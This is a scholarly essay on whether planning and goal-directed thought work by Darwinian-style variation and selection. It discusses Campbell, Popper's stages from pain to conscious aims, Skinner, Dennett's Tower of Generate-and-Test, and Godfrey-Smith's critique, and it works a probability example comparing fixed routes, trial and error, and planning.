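A genetic mutation is no more likely to occur because the organism needs it, whereas people's guesses do seem to depend on what they need. Stein and Lipton (1989) set out this objection in *Where Guesses Come From* before answering it. An astronomer who needs a new hypothesis about asteroids comes up with one about asteroids, usually a fairly sensible one. That would be extremely unlikely if scientists guessed as blindly as genes mutate.

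Part of their answer is that we may not see the bad guesses. They borrow an example from Dennett, in which a swindler writes to a long list of gamblers. He tells half of them that a team will win and the other half that it will lose, then writes again only to those who received the correct prediction. If he starts with 6,400 names, after five matches 200 people have seen him get all five right. A scientist's failures could disappear in similar ways, because she may have rejected them unconsciously or forgotten them. She may also have guessed luckily and worked out her reasons afterwards.

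Stein and Lipton don't think this is enough, and find it wild to suppose that Kepler reached his laws of planetary motion by simple hidden guesswork. They accept that rules of thumb, which they call heuristics, guide much of our guessing. A chemist puzzled by one compound, for example, will start from what explains the behaviour of similar compounds. But they argue that most heuristics came from earlier variation and selection, and that evolution has something comparable. A wing had to develop from simpler structures that were useful for something else, perhaps a half-wing for trapping insects, because it could not appear in a single mutation. These earlier structures limited what later mutations could produce.

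This agrees with Campbell's claim that the shortcuts came from blind trials, but that origin doesn't make thinking that now uses them blind. A chemist with good heuristics, for example, may need only one guess.

The disagreement is partly about the word "blind". Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, blames the long dispute on both sides' failure to define their terms. He proposes describing each idea by how likely it was to occur to the thinker, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the thinker already knew about its usefulness. If our walker thinks of the bridge first and knows it will get her across, her idea is hardly blind. Wondering next whether there might be stepping stones upstream would be much closer to blind. Most planning probably mixes both kinds of idea, so it isn't very useful to ask whether thought as a whole is blind.

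Campbell's reply also raises the suspicion that his theory is true by definition. If someone finds guidance in a search, Campbell can attribute it to earlier blind trials, and if those trials were guided too, to still earlier ones. And if a "genuine" gain in knowledge means one that existing knowledge could not have supplied, it follows that nobody could have known beforehand which attempt would succeed.

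Cziko discusses this worry in *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Without Miracles*, and quotes the reply that we can imagine a world in which people gain knowledge through prayer or meditation, so it's a substantive claim that ours is different. Many philosophers also believed that experience stamps associations on a passive mind, and Campbell meant to contradict them. Cziko himself gives cases in which something comes to fit without selection. For example, a locksmith can put a blank key into a lock and use the marks the lock leaves on it to cut a working key, without making many keys and discarding the ones that don't fit.

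He concludes that Campbell is right about the origin of new knowledge, but goes too far if he means that every process that produces a fit now works by selection.

### Whether planning is Darwinian selection

The walker's three crossings produce no copies of themselves, so they lack the replication that Hull and his colleagues require. In *Creativity as cognitive selection*, Simonton (2001) asks how Campbell's model of thought fits their account.

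Longer planning comes closer to meeting that requirement. Someone planning a month's journey may keep the best itinerary so far, change two stops, compare the versions and keep the better one, so each new itinerary inherits most of the last. Cziko calls this kind of process cumulative selection and contrasts it with trying ten keys in a door, where a failure only rules out that key. The process only loosely resembles selection in a population, where many variants reproduce at once, because the traveller usually revises one plan at a time.

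Campbell did not think the missing offspring mattered, because he saw biological evolution as one example of a more general process and did not expect other examples to match it in detail. He and Bickhard apply this idea very widely, even to gravel that collects at the edges of a road because passing tyres keep knocking it away from everywhere else. Planning is certainly selection under so broad a definition. But gravel has no goals, so classifying planning as selection in this sense explains little about where a planner's goals come from.

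The other difference from natural selection is that a planner represents its goal beforehand. Dietrich (2025), in *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture*, uses this to build a scale from blind to "sighted" processes. Natural selection is blind, because the demands of the environment don't influence which variants arise. When people explore an unfamiliar problem, their brains predict where a solution might be and direct some of their attempts towards it. Dietrich considers this partly sighted, but still a form of variation and selection. He considers learning fully sighted, because the learner knows what to correct from the difference between the expected and the actual result.

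His description of learning suits someone who reaches for a cup, misses it by an inch and adjusts the next reach. It suits Thorndike's cats less well, since they could learn from being released that something had worked, but not how to improve on a failure. His treatment of thought is more useful here because it allows a goal to influence which candidates a planner considers as well as which one she chooses. The walker wants to reach the other bank, so she considers bridges and logs but not unrelated actions such as whistling.

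A process can be selection even when the selector has a goal in mind. A gardener who wants bigger tomatoes saves seed from the plants with the biggest fruit. The plants vary, she selects among them, and their offspring inherit their traits. Darwin used breeders like her to introduce natural selection. A planner also has an aim and a standard, but chooses among imagined candidates, which seldom reproduce. Planning is therefore selection in a broad sense, but not natural selection.

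The gardener's aim explains her choices, and Bickhard and Campbell likewise treat explanation by goals as a separate form of explanation, one that requires an agent capable of having goals. Their theory can still help to explain why the agent prefers some outcomes to others, but it has more trouble explaining how those preferences apply to imagined outcomes. A burn hurts because it damages the skin. An imagined burn does no damage, so if pain is to select among imagined actions, the thought of being burnt must have some of the force of the burn itself. Bain had explained this by association. Campbell's hierarchy includes a criterion for judging imagined results, but does not explain how a standard that evolved to respond to actual events came to respond to imagined ones. Popper, who drew on Campbell's work, went on to connect imagined trials with conscious aims.

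## Popper on how imagined trials produce conscious aims, 1965–1978

Karl Popper held that science advances when people propose bold theories and then try to refute them. He had compared this process with natural selection since at least the 1930s, as Nanay (2011) shows in *Popper's Darwinian Analogy*. In lectures of 1965 and 1977 he extended the comparison to animals that try out actions in their heads. In the later lecture he also proposed a series of steps, missing from Campbell's hierarchy, by which imagined trials could lead to conscious aims.

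### Hypotheses that die in our stead

Popper gave the lecture "Of Clouds and Clocks" at Washington University in St. Louis on 21 April 1965, according to the Hoover Institution's catalogue, *Popper (Sir Karl R.) papers, 1928-1995*. The lecture honoured the physicist Arthur Holly Compton and took up his puzzle about how abstract things such as aims, rules and agreements can control the movements of a body. *Freedom And Plastic Control* (online 2020) repeats Compton's example. Compton had promised to give a lecture on a certain date, and his work then took him to the Rocky Mountains and across the ocean to Italy. His audience still trusted him to appear, though his arrival was very improbable in physical terms.

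Popper used "clouds" to mean irregular, unpredictable systems, such as a swarm of gnats, and "clocks" to mean regular, predictable ones. Compton had designed a model of free decision in which a single quantum jump determines whether a bomb explodes, though he did not much like it. In a passage that Information Philosopher reprints, Popper objects that this is no better than tossing a penny, which people do when they cannot make up their minds. He says we need something between perfect chance and perfect determinism to understand rational behaviour.

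Popper's answer was "plastic control", which limits what happens without fixing it. In a soap bubble, the film stops the air from drifting away and the air stops the film from collapsing, so each controls the other, but not rigidly. Compton's promise was also a plastic control, because it ruled out staying in Italy but left him free to choose his ship.

Popper described an organism as a hierarchy of such controls, which evolve by trial and error. Errors can disappear because the organisms that make them die, but organisms can also evolve controls, such as eyes, that warn them of an error before it kills them. Eventually, Popper said, this makes it possible "for our hypotheses to die in our stead". O'Hear, in his *Introduction* to a collection of lectures on Popper, explains that humans can do this because they can express their attempted solutions in symbols outside their bodies, where criticism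 can eliminate a theory without harming anyone. Dennett later named animals that test actions internally "Popperian creatures".

However, discarding an action in imagination is different from discarding a hypothesis. Suppose a man thinks of walking across a frozen lake, expects to fall through and goes round instead. He has rejected the action because of a hypothesis about the ice, but he hasn't tested that hypothesis. If the ice is a foot thick, he may take the long way round all winter without finding out. To correct his mistake, he would have to drill a hole or listen to a fisherman who has drilled one.

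So planning alone lets a planner reject a dangerous action instead of dying from it, but a hypothesis is rejected only if someone criticises it. Popper thought that animals could not criticise their hypotheses. He said in 1977 that an animal holds its hypotheses dogmatically and may perish with them.

### Selection that looks like instruction

In 1955 Niels Jerne proposed that the body already has a great variety of antibodies, and that an invading molecule only causes it to make more of those that happen to fit. Many immunologists once believed instead that the invader acts as a mould for the antibody that will bind to it. People easily suppose, as they did, that when something fits its surroundings, the surroundings gave it its shape. Both theories predict that the blood will fill with matching antibodies, but the mould theory explains the match by instruction from outside, and Jerne's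 explains it by selection.

Popper favoured explanations by selection at every level, from genes to scientific theories. He liked to borrow the art historian Ernst Gombrich's phrase "making comes before matching". Gombrich meant that a painter begins with a ready-made schema and corrects it against the scene. Popper applied the phrase to expectations and perceptions, which an animal must produce before they can be tested against the world.

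Ter Hark's *Tracing the Genesis of an Idea* describes the pattern Popper saw in both animal learning and research. The learner forms a problem or an expectation, tries several solutions, and eliminates those that fail. Popper thought most of the dispositions an animal brings to this process are inborn, and that the rest modify inborn ones. People acquire English or German, for example, but inherit the disposition to learn some human language.

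In the 1977 lecture, Popper says that natural selection can in principle simulate both the work of a creator and human action towards an aim. An eye, for example, looks as if somebody made it for seeing. A theory of goals therefore has to explain how some animals went from seeming to have aims to actually having them.

Popper changed his mind about how people produce their trials. Nanay argues that until the 1960s Popper compared scientific conjectures to accidental mutations. Colleagues, especially the philosopher Imre Lakatos, then convinced him that scientists develop their theories in response to objections. By 1965 Popper said that trials are not completely random, because an organism that learns from its mistakes sets up controls that suppress some trials in advance. O'Hear reports an example from the philosopher John Worrall, who showed that Augustin Fresnel developed the wave theory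 of light by arguing systematically from what people already knew.

According to Nanay, Popper kept the analogy and looked for a reading of natural selection on which mutations would not be completely random either. Biologists were unimpressed. His friend Peter Medawar repeatedly advised him not to publish, and Ernst Mayr told Popper he was "not too happy" with the treatment of natural selection. Nanay also finds that Popper contradicted himself about whether conjectures are blind. In a 1973 lecture he said they are not, but in a reply to critics from the same year he said they are, and that blind conjectures can still be directed at a goal.

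The reply to critics seems nearer the truth. Someone who feels along the wall of a strange room for the light switch has a goal but doesn't know where to put her hand. Nanay's criticisms are serious for the analogy between science and evolution, but less serious for Popper's account of planning, which requires only that an animal have several possible actions to choose from and some way of rejecting the worse ones. That account doesn't depend on whether mutations are random.

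Popper now also gave chance a role, saying in 1977 that a choice can draw on a repertoire of random events without being random itself. Suppose a composer rolls dice to generate tunes and keeps the one she likes best. Her choice isn't random even though the tunes are, because she chooses among them by taste.

### From pain to aims

Popper gave the lecture "Natural Selection and the Emergence of Mind" at Darwin College, Cambridge, on 8 November 1977, and the journal *Dialectica* published it in 1978. The lecture's fourth section contains his conjecture about the origin of consciousness.

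Popper's argument starts from a distinction he took from Mayr. A closed behavioural programme specifies in detail what an animal does, while an open programme leaves some alternatives undecided, though it may make one more likely than another. Natural selection should favour open programmes where the environment is complex and changes irregularly, since no fixed routine would suit it. Popper conjectures that consciousness began with the choices that open programmes leave to the animal.

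Popper suggests a warning signal as a possible first stage. An animal with choices can begin a movement that will injure it. Animals may evolve something like irritation, discomfort or pain that makes them stop and do something else before the damage is too great, and perhaps fear evolves in the same way. Natural selection will favour the animals that draw back. They don't yet have to imagine anything, but the signal already warns them of future harm. A child who snatches her hand from a hot pan has suffered only a little of the harm she would have suffered by leaving it there.

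At the second stage, animals try out possible movements in imagination before making them. Popper suggests that this imagining may have begun as incipient signals from the brain towards the muscles, which served as a model of the movement and its possible results. He credits Richard Dawkins with working out similar speculations in more detail. Natural selection should favour animals that imagine their movements first, because they can reject a fatal mistake without making it. Popper compares the process to playing through the possibilities on a screen to select one.

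Popper places the appearance of conscious aims at the third stage. Instinctive behaviour may have served purposes earlier, but once an animal imagines several actions and has to choose, he says, it must evaluate the end state of each. It may reject an end state because it anticipates pain, or accept one eagerly. He suggests that this eager acceptance may come to characterise the consciousness of an aim. His example of purposeful action is hunting. He adds that animals may come to prefer one kind of food, and so one kind of habitat, to another.

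Suppose a fox sees a hen in a fenced run. It imagines jumping the fence and expects to land on the wire. Then it imagines digging underneath and reaching the hen. If the thought of having the hen leads the fox to choose digging, the fox has a projected goal.

Popper's account gives a good reason why a planner has to value outcomes in advance, since a fox that did not care how the jump and the tunnel ended would gain nothing from imagining them. But this creates a problem for the order of his stages. If imagining is useless without evaluation, natural selection could not have favoured imagining first and added evaluation later. Either the two evolved together or animals could already evaluate outcomes when they began to imagine them.

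Popper's remark about incipient signals suggests how the second possibility might work. When an animal starts to prepare a movement that once hurt it, the preparation might arouse some of the old fear, and the animal would stop. It would have rejected the movement before performing it, through the kind of association that Bain described. A more deliberate comparison of outcomes could have developed from this. This account would also help explain how a standard that responds to real burns comes to respond to imagined ones, which Campbell left unresolved. It is only a guess, and Popper also presented his stages as conjectures, with no experiment to show that any species had passed through them.

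Popper also does not explain how positive evaluation developed. Pain and fear give an animal reasons to stop, but no outcome to pursue. Ashby's homeostat, for example, had limits to stay within but did not represent a goal. An animal with an aim has to find an outcome attractive and keep it in mind while considering how to bring it about. Popper includes eager acceptance at the third stage, but he does not describe an earlier attraction from which it could have developed, in the way that anticipated pain could develop from pain. Hunger and sexual desire are obvious possible sources.

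Even with this addition, the stages would not explain why an animal wants one thing and not another. The same stages could produce a fox eager for hens or a rabbit eager for clover. To explain that difference, we have to go back to first-level selection and to the standards that Campbell called vicarious selectors. Foxes that were eager for clover would presumably have left few cubs.

### Whether people choose their own ends

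Popper nevertheless believed that people are free to choose their aims. In a passage from the 1977 lecture, quoted in Marciszewski's *Karl Popper o ewolucji i cudzie emergencji*, he says that natural selection removed neither the marvel of creativity nor "the freedom of choosing our own ends and our own purposes" from the scientific picture of the universe.

Popper says little about the standard a person would use to make this choice, so he does not deal with the regress of standards. If she used no standard, the choice would be like tossing a penny, which he had already rejected as a model of rational decision. O'Hear agrees with the political theorist Kenneth Minogue that Popper's discussions of value, though deeply felt, are "analytically rather thin". That seems a fair description of Popper's claim about ends.

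In his 1967 lecture "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", Popper had made the more helpful suggestion that aims develop through feedback from earlier aims and from the results of action, including unintended ones, and are not simply given to animals or people. For example, an animal breaks through the undergrowth to reach a drinking place, and others follow because that way is easier. Eventually there is a path, although no animal set out to make one. The path can then create new needs and aims.

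This makes it easier to understand how a person's ends can change without her first setting them all aside. She acts on the ends she has, and her actions give her opportunities for new ones. Dewey's account of targets is similar, since people throw things before they have anything to aim at. But feedback can also give someone a new end without her choosing it. For example, a man who takes a job for the money may gradually come to care about the work, perhaps without ever deciding to.

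Popper thought that cultural products greatly increase this effect. In *Three Worlds* (1978), he argues that the universe contains at least three interacting parts. World 1 consists of physical things and World 2 of mental states. World 3 contains the products of the human mind, such as stories, symphonies and scientific theories.

The counting numbers were among Popper's favourite examples. He held that people invented them but discovered the prime numbers, which existed as soon as the counting numbers did. The same goes for problems about primes, such as whether there is a largest one (Euclid proved that there is not). A mathematician who wants to solve such a problem therefore has a goal that nobody had in mind when people started to count.

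This partly explains why a person might work for years on a proof that will bring her nothing. People don't inherit an appetite for theorems, so culture had to make the goal available to her. Popper's theory explains well how such goals become available. It is less helpful in explaining why a person adopts one, since most people can hear of an unsolved problem about primes without wanting to work on it.

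In the 1977 lecture, Popper says that language and World 3 make criticism possible because they allow people to separate themselves from their hypotheses. He hoped that people would learn to kill their theories instead of one another. People can criticise many aims in the same way. A town might drop its plan for a dam if an engineer shows that the valley will flood even with one. The engineer has refuted the prediction that the dam would prevent flooding, and the town wanted the dam only as a means to that end. It is much less clear what could refute a final goal, since it involves no prediction that could fail.

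### Whether consciousness does any of the work

Every step in the sequence from pain to aims requires that feelings affect what animals do. T. H. Huxley had denied this in 1874. He compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the work of the engine without influencing it. Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism.

Popper thought that a Darwinian could not accept the view that consciousness does nothing. Natural selection favours a trait because of what the trait does for survival and reproduction, so it could not have favoured a consciousness that did nothing. If natural selection is to explain the mind, the mind must have effects, as when pain makes an animal stop what it is doing.

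The main reply is that evolution also preserves by-products. The philosopher Frank Jackson gave the example of a polar bear's coat in "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982). The coat's weight does the bear no good, but a coat that warm has to be heavy. Consciousness could likewise be an unavoidable by-product of useful brain processes. Popper could not easily reject this reply, because he says earlier in the same lecture that natural selection alone does not explain everything in evolution.

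William James gives a better argument in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Pleasure tends to go with what is good for an animal, and pain with what is bad for it. If feelings had no effects, James asked, why should burning not be delightful and breathing agonising, since animals would behave just as they do now? Jackson's reply might explain why feelings exist, but not why they suit the behaviour so well. An epiphenomenalist can say that the laws linking brains to feelings just happen to produce this match, which is possible but not very satisfying.

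James's argument gives some reason to think that pain and pleasure affect behaviour, but it does not establish Popper's view that the mind is distinct from the brain and acts on it. If pain is a process in the nervous system, as many materialists believe, it has all the effects of that process, and nothing else needs to act on the brain.

The third stage probably does not require feelings. The animal must rate the end states it imagines, and the ratings must influence its choice. A chess program does this with the positions it looks ahead to, and few people believe that it feels eager to reach any of them. The aims in Popper's account turn out to be conscious because he describes the ratings as feelings from the start. His account therefore explains how an animal comes to have projected goals more convincingly than it explains why the animal is conscious of them.

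### A new category of selection

Animals' preferences may have influenced evolution as well as resulting from it. In 1961 Popper suggested that an animal's control system can evolve independently of its limbs and organs and develop ahead of them. In *Popper and Darwinism*, Watkins (1995) found "a real nugget" in Popper's evolutionary writings, and O'Hear summarises Watkins's version of the idea. If the control system leads an animal to attempt more than its body can yet do well, the animal can exploit small bodily changes that would otherwise have gone unused. For example, if birds acquire a taste for insects under bark, a slightly longer beak that made no difference before now gets them more food.

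Popper's version involved two kinds of genes, which natural selection affects in different ways, and Nanay thinks Popper's contemporaries were right to dismiss it. But the example of the birds requires only that a change in what animals seek can change which bodies do well, and that is hard to dispute.

Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) make a broader claim of this kind in *Consciousness*, a paper in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*. They propose a new category, "mental selection", for choices an animal makes during its life and directs towards patterns it consciously perceives and evaluates by feeling. They connect it with "unlimited associative learning", an open-ended form of learning that lets an animal distinguish complex combinations of features or actions and pursue goals whose priority varies with its bodily needs. In their view, interactions between predators and prey,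 or between possible mates, then produced intricate patterns of emotion and movement that could not have existed before consciousness. They date the first of these patterns to the Cambrian, which began about 540 million years ago.

Despite its name, mental selection differs from second-level selection. A bird that has eaten a foul-tasting butterfly may avoid others with the same wing pattern. It chooses among butterflies it can see and doesn't have to imagine eating one. If many birds do this, foul-tasting butterflies with conspicuous wings will survive better, so the birds' likes and dislikes become part of the environment that selects butterflies. A gardener who saves seed from her biggest tomatoes selects in much the same way, and Jablonka and Ginsburg describe mental selection as the basis on which human artificial selection emerged.

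Jablonka and Ginsburg also reverse part of Popper's order. In his lecture, animals imagine actions and then have to evaluate the results. Jablonka and Ginsburg think that animals first evaluated what they perceived, and that imaginative animals evolved later, on this basis. Their order avoids the problem with Popper's, because liking and disliking are useful even to an animal that cannot imagine anything.

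It is harder to say whether mental selection requires consciousness. The butterflies would fare the same if the bird learned to avoid them without feeling anything. Jablonka and Ginsburg's case would be stronger if animals had to be conscious to learn in this open-ended way. One experiment on humans gives limited support to such a link. Robert Clark and Larry Squire (1998) played people a tone that signalled a puff of air to the eye. When the tone continued until the puff, people learned to blink in time whether or not they had noticed that the tone predicted the puff. When a short silence separated the two, only those who had noticed learned. Awareness may have helped these people link the tone to the puff across the silence, or some other process in the brain may have produced both the awareness and the blinking.

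## Skinner, Dennett and the levels of generate-and-test, 1975–2018

### Skinner's three levels

In Popper's account, animals need aims before they can choose among the actions they imagine. Skinner thought psychology could do without aims, conscious or not. In *Selection by Consequences* he explains human behaviour by three kinds of selection, all of which depend on what has already happened.

Natural selection gives the members of a species behaviour that suits the conditions in which their ancestors lived. Conditioning can adapt a single animal's behaviour to conditions its ancestors never met. On Skinner's account, a culture evolves because its practices help the group as a whole, even if individuals follow them for their own benefit. A farmer, for example, may keep up a new way of planting because it gives him more grain.

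Skinner also explains how natural selection set up conditioning. If animals eat a certain food only because eating it helped their ancestors survive, the food need not be rewarding, and Skinner presumes it isn't. Once a species has evolved to find food rewarding, its members can learn any behaviour that brings them food, and in humans this eventually led to farming. Instead of selecting the action directly, natural selection then determines what is rewarding, and the reward selects the action. But a reward still reinforces behaviour when it no longer helps survival or reproduction. Skinner's examples are eating unhealthy food and sexual behaviour unrelated to procreation.

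Skinner's cultural level may also help explain the cathedral builder. He says that cultures can induce people to suffer or die as heroes or martyrs. A culture could also induce people to work on a building they will never see finished, and the practice would last if groups with such projects held together better. But the individual mason still needs wages, praise or something else he finds rewarding, because the group's survival does not motivate him.

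Skinner does not give planning a level of its own, because he thinks talk of purpose really refers to the past. He says the results of a learned action are "merely similar to the consequences which have shaped and maintained it", not what the action is for. On this view, a man walks to the kitchen because earlier walks there ended with a glass of water. Skinner also denies that people store information about past rewards and consult it before they act. He thinks the rewards have changed them, so they behave differently.

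Skinner later wrote that selection prepares an organism only for a future that resembles the past. He said that conditioning corrects this flaw in natural selection, and that culture corrects the same flaw in conditioning. The B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes the passage from his *Upon Further Reflection*.

Skinner is right that tomorrow's glass of water cannot cause today's walk. But Craik had already explained how a prediction can guide an action without the future influencing it. Experience may also change a person by giving her a model. An engineer can use a model of a river to work out what a higher dam would do, even if the model contains no copy of any past flood.

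Skinner's account has more trouble with someone in a new situation. Suppose a woman who has never crossed a river on a log refuses to step onto a rotten one. Skinner can point to branches that have broken under her, and to warnings from other people, since he thinks advice lets us profit from what others have learned. These events are all in the past, as he says, but his account leaves out how she connects what she knows about rotten wood with what she knows about deep water, when nobody has rewarded her for connecting them.

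### Dennett's argument from intelligence

Dennett opens *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (1975) with a remark by the poet Paul Valéry, who said that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to recognise which are worth having. Valéry meant two parts of a single inventor, and thought genius lay mostly in the part that chooses. Dennett asks why this seems plausible, and whether it is a fact about people or follows from what we mean by inventing.

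Valéry's remark is weak as an explanation of intelligence because the part that chooses is already intelligent. Dennett holds that psychology must explain intelligence without presupposing it. If we explain a good chess move by an inner strategist who sees that the move is good, we then have to explain the strategist. Natural selection avoids this regress, since neither a mutation nor a death requires any understanding. The law of effect also avoids it, since the reward strengthened whatever Thorndike's cat had just done, and the cat did not have to know why licking opened the door.

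In Godfrey-Smith's summary, Dennett concludes that whenever behaviour becomes better adapted, the improvement must ultimately come from a process of generating candidates and testing them. A behaviourist could agree with this, but Dennett adds that the testing environment can be inside the animal. One process in the brain proposes actions, and another accepts or rejects them before the animal moves. This is faster and safer than trying the actions out. Programmers in artificial intelligence were already writing programs that generated possible solutions and tested them against criteria. They could speak of a program's plans and preferences while knowing that every step was mechanical.

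The criteria of the inner test must come from earlier selection, whether genetic or learned, to avoid another regress. Dennett therefore reaches the same conclusion as Campbell, though he starts from a rule about good explanation instead of a theory of knowledge.

The argument establishes that intelligence must be made of parts that are not intelligent. It is less clear that those parts must generate and test, since, as with Campbell's theory, the trial and error may have occurred only in the process that produced them. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies correctly without trying wrong answers, even if its designers made many mistakes while developing it.

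Dennett's *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* (2001), a lecture to the American Philosophical Association, contains a thought experiment in which Dr Frankenstein builds a creature called Spakesheare, which writes a play called *Spamlet*. If Frankenstein stored the finished text in its memory, all the trial and error was over before Spakesheare wrote a word. At the other extreme, Frankenstein gives it artificial memories and an obsessive desire to write a play, and Spakesheare drafts scenes and discards most of them. It guides this search by its own evaluations, and by evaluations of those evaluations. Dennett thinks real minds fall at many points in between.

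Dennett makes a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, the world champion it beat. Neither can examine every line of play, so both ignore most of them. Programmers had done much of Deep Blue's preparatory work, and coaches and books had done much of Kasparov's. Dennett says there is no evidence that Kasparov's methods are "entirely unlike" the computer's, since nobody knows how his brain finds good moves. This is a fair reply to people who are sure the methods differ, but it isn't evidence that Kasparov's brain generates and tests moves. Dennett's confidence that it does something like this rests mostly on the lack of a worked-out alternative.

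The example also separates two kinds of standard. Spakesheare can revise its view of what makes a good scene, but its desire to write a play came from Frankenstein, and nothing in the story suggests that any amount of searching would have produced that desire. In Dennett's account of human purposes, natural selection plays Frankenstein's role.

### Four kinds of creature

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett developed the argument into the Tower of Generate-and-Test, which has four floors, each for a different kind of creature.

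A Darwinian creature cannot learn from the results of its behaviour. If its inherited behaviour is bad, it dies or leaves few young, and only the population improves. But selection among such creatures can eventually produce one with several possible actions and a built-in sensitivity to things such as food and pain.

A Skinnerian creature has these and repeats whichever actions turn out well. This teaches it what its actions lead to, and it comes to like or dislike things that its genes did not specify.

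A Popperian creature can use that knowledge and those likes and dislikes to test an action in an internal model before performing it. It makes the dangerous trials there and performs only the actions that pass.

Gregorian creatures use what others have found out, which they learn mainly through language. Dennett named them after Richard Gregory, a British psychologist who thought tools make their users more intelligent. Someone who has read that a certain mushroom is deadly can reject it without ever having seen anyone eat one. She still needs the Popperian ability to apply the warning to the mushroom in her hand.

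Dennett's Gregorian floor partly overlaps with Skinner's cultural level, but the Popperian floor below it has no counterpart in Skinner's scheme.

### Eight routes to water

The numbers in this example are invented. A thirsty animal stands where eight paths meet. One path leads to water, two lead to quicksand that will kill it, and five lead nowhere. For simplicity, the animal cannot die of thirst.

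Suppose first that the animal is born with a fixed route, drawn at random. It reaches water with probability 1/8 and dies with probability 2/8. Otherwise it walks out and back along an empty path for the rest of its life. Seven in every eight animals fail to find water, but if only those that drink have young, and the young inherit the route, the whole next generation will find it.

An animal that learns tries a path, comes back if it finds nothing, and tries a new one, until it finds water or dies. The empty paths delay it only slightly, and it tries 2.25 paths on average. Whether it survives depends on which of the other three paths it tries first. Two of them are deadly, so it dies with probability 2/3.

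Learning has raised the animal's chance of getting water from 1/8 to 1/3, but has also made it much more likely to die. Trial and error works well when mistakes do little harm, as with Thorndike's cats, but poorly when a mistake can be fatal, as with quicksand.

A planner first predicts where each path ends. Suppose it always recognises the path to water and always sees that the empty paths are empty, but mistakes each deadly path for a path to water with probability 0.1, independently of the other. It then picks at random among the paths that seem to lead to water. There are three possibilities:

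- With probability 0.81 it recognises both deadly paths, and it is safe.
- With probability 0.18 it is wrong about exactly one of them, and dies half the time.
- With probability 0.01 it is wrong about both, and dies two times in three.

Its chance of dying is therefore 0.18 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 2/3, or about 0.097.

| Animal | Reaches water | Dies | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed route | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
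| Trial and error | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Planning | 0.903 | 0.097 | 0 |

The benefit depends on how accurate the model is. If the planner mistakes a deadly path for water with probability *e*, it dies with probability *e* − *e*²/3. When *e* is 1, this is 2/3, so a planner that cannot tell quicksand from water does no better than the animal that learns by trial and error. When *e* is above about 0.28, the planner is more likely to die than the animal with the fixed route, though it is still far more likely to drink.

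A Gregorian creature might do better still. If an older animal has warned it about one of the two deadly paths, the creature can misjudge only the other, and its chance of dying falls from 0.097 to 0.05.

Suppose that one of the five paths without water passes a salt lick, and that the planner has had plenty to drink but is short of salt. It makes the same eight predictions and again takes the path whose predicted result it rates highest, which now leads to the salt. Its model and procedure are the same as before, but it rates the results by a different standard. The animal with the fixed route takes its usual path. An animal that has learned to take the path to water will probably still take it, at least at first.

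Planning can explain how a need for salt leads an animal down a path it has never had a reason to take, but not why the animal wants salt. We could replace the salt with anything, even something harmful, and the planner would look for it just as efficiently.

### Learning that is not trial and error

Godfrey-Smith thinks Dennett's tower is missing a level. He puts animals capable of classical conditioning between the Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures, and names them after David Hume, who described how, after ideas have occurred together, one later brings the other to mind.

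He separates the two kinds of learning partly because classical conditioning needs so little machinery. A simple version involves three nerve cells in a dog. One responds to food, one to a bell, and one makes the dog salivate. At first only the food cell can set off the salivating cell. But if the bell regularly comes with food, the bell cell and the salivating cell will often be active together. A connection between cells that fire together can grow stronger, until the bell is enough on its own. The dog has learned something useful, although nothing in it tried out alternatives or registered whether salivating did any good. An animal that learns from reward, by contrast, needs some way for the results of its actions to change what it does later.

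The distribution of the two abilities among animals also suggests that they are different. Godfrey-Smith relies on a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng. Researchers have found classical conditioning in a very wide range of animals, including a nematode worm with 302 neurons. They have found learning from reward in animals including bees, crabs and crickets, but the review lists no case in spiders or wasps, though both can be classically conditioned. On this evidence, every animal that can learn from reward can also be classically conditioned, but not the other way round. Godfrey-Smith is cautious about the gaps because experimenters may have used the wrong test or may not have published a failure.

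Some specialists doubt that the two can be separated so neatly. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs points out that an animal that gets food by pressing a lever might just be learning that the experience of pressing predicts food, much as a bell does. Godfrey-Smith seems right to answer that this expectation would not make the animal press, and that the animal could only wait for the lever to go down and then get ready to eat.

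Classical conditioning lets an animal adapt within its lifetime, but it does not work by selection. If it evolved before trial-and-error learning, natural selection produced a non-selective way of learning before a selective one. This is awkward for the claim that generate-and-test is present wherever behaviour improves, though Godfrey-Smith agrees with Dennett that selection comes first overall.

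### From tower to network

A tower also requires the abilities to come in a fixed order. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is roughly true up to the Skinnerian creatures and probably false beyond them. Bees can learn to choose the larger of two objects and apply the rule to sizes they have never seen. Octopuses forage along long, looping paths and still find their way home, often from a new direction. Red-footed tortoises and a species of stingray have shown imitation, although neither has much of a social life. New Caledonian crows use tools but failed a test of causal understanding that two-year-old children passed. An animal can apparently have any one of these abilities without the others.

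Imitation is the most troublesome case for Dennett's order, because it lets an animal benefit from another's trials without testing anything internally. But it is useful only while some animals still learn for themselves, as Godfrey-Smith illustrates with a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers. Imitators in a population of individual learners do well at first, since they get the right behaviour without making the mistakes themselves. As they become common, they increasingly copy one another, and when the environment changes they copy behaviour that no longer works. The population settles at a mixture of the two types in which, under Rogers's assumptions, the average animal does no better than if every animal learned alone.

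By requiring an internal consequence-assessor, Godfrey-Smith also criticizes Dennett, who sometimes counts as Popperian any animal that uses information to filter its actions before trying them for the first time. That definition includes fish and many other animals. An animal at the eight paths that avoided any path smelling of rotting flesh would count, even if it had no expectation about what lay at the end. Godfrey-Smith is surely right to ask for more, since otherwise little would distinguish a Popperian creature from a well-equipped Humean one.

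### Combining facts learned separately

Another test is whether an animal can do something it could not have learned directly. In *Human Minds*, the philosopher David Papineau looks for a form of means-end reasoning that only humans have, but for each standard he tries, he finds an animal that meets it.

Papineau begins with a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when it is in danger. One day a predator appears and there are no apples on the ground. We would shake the tree, but his primate will not, because only hunger makes it shake trees. It has both of the facts it needs but cannot put them together, whether its two habits are inborn or conditioned.

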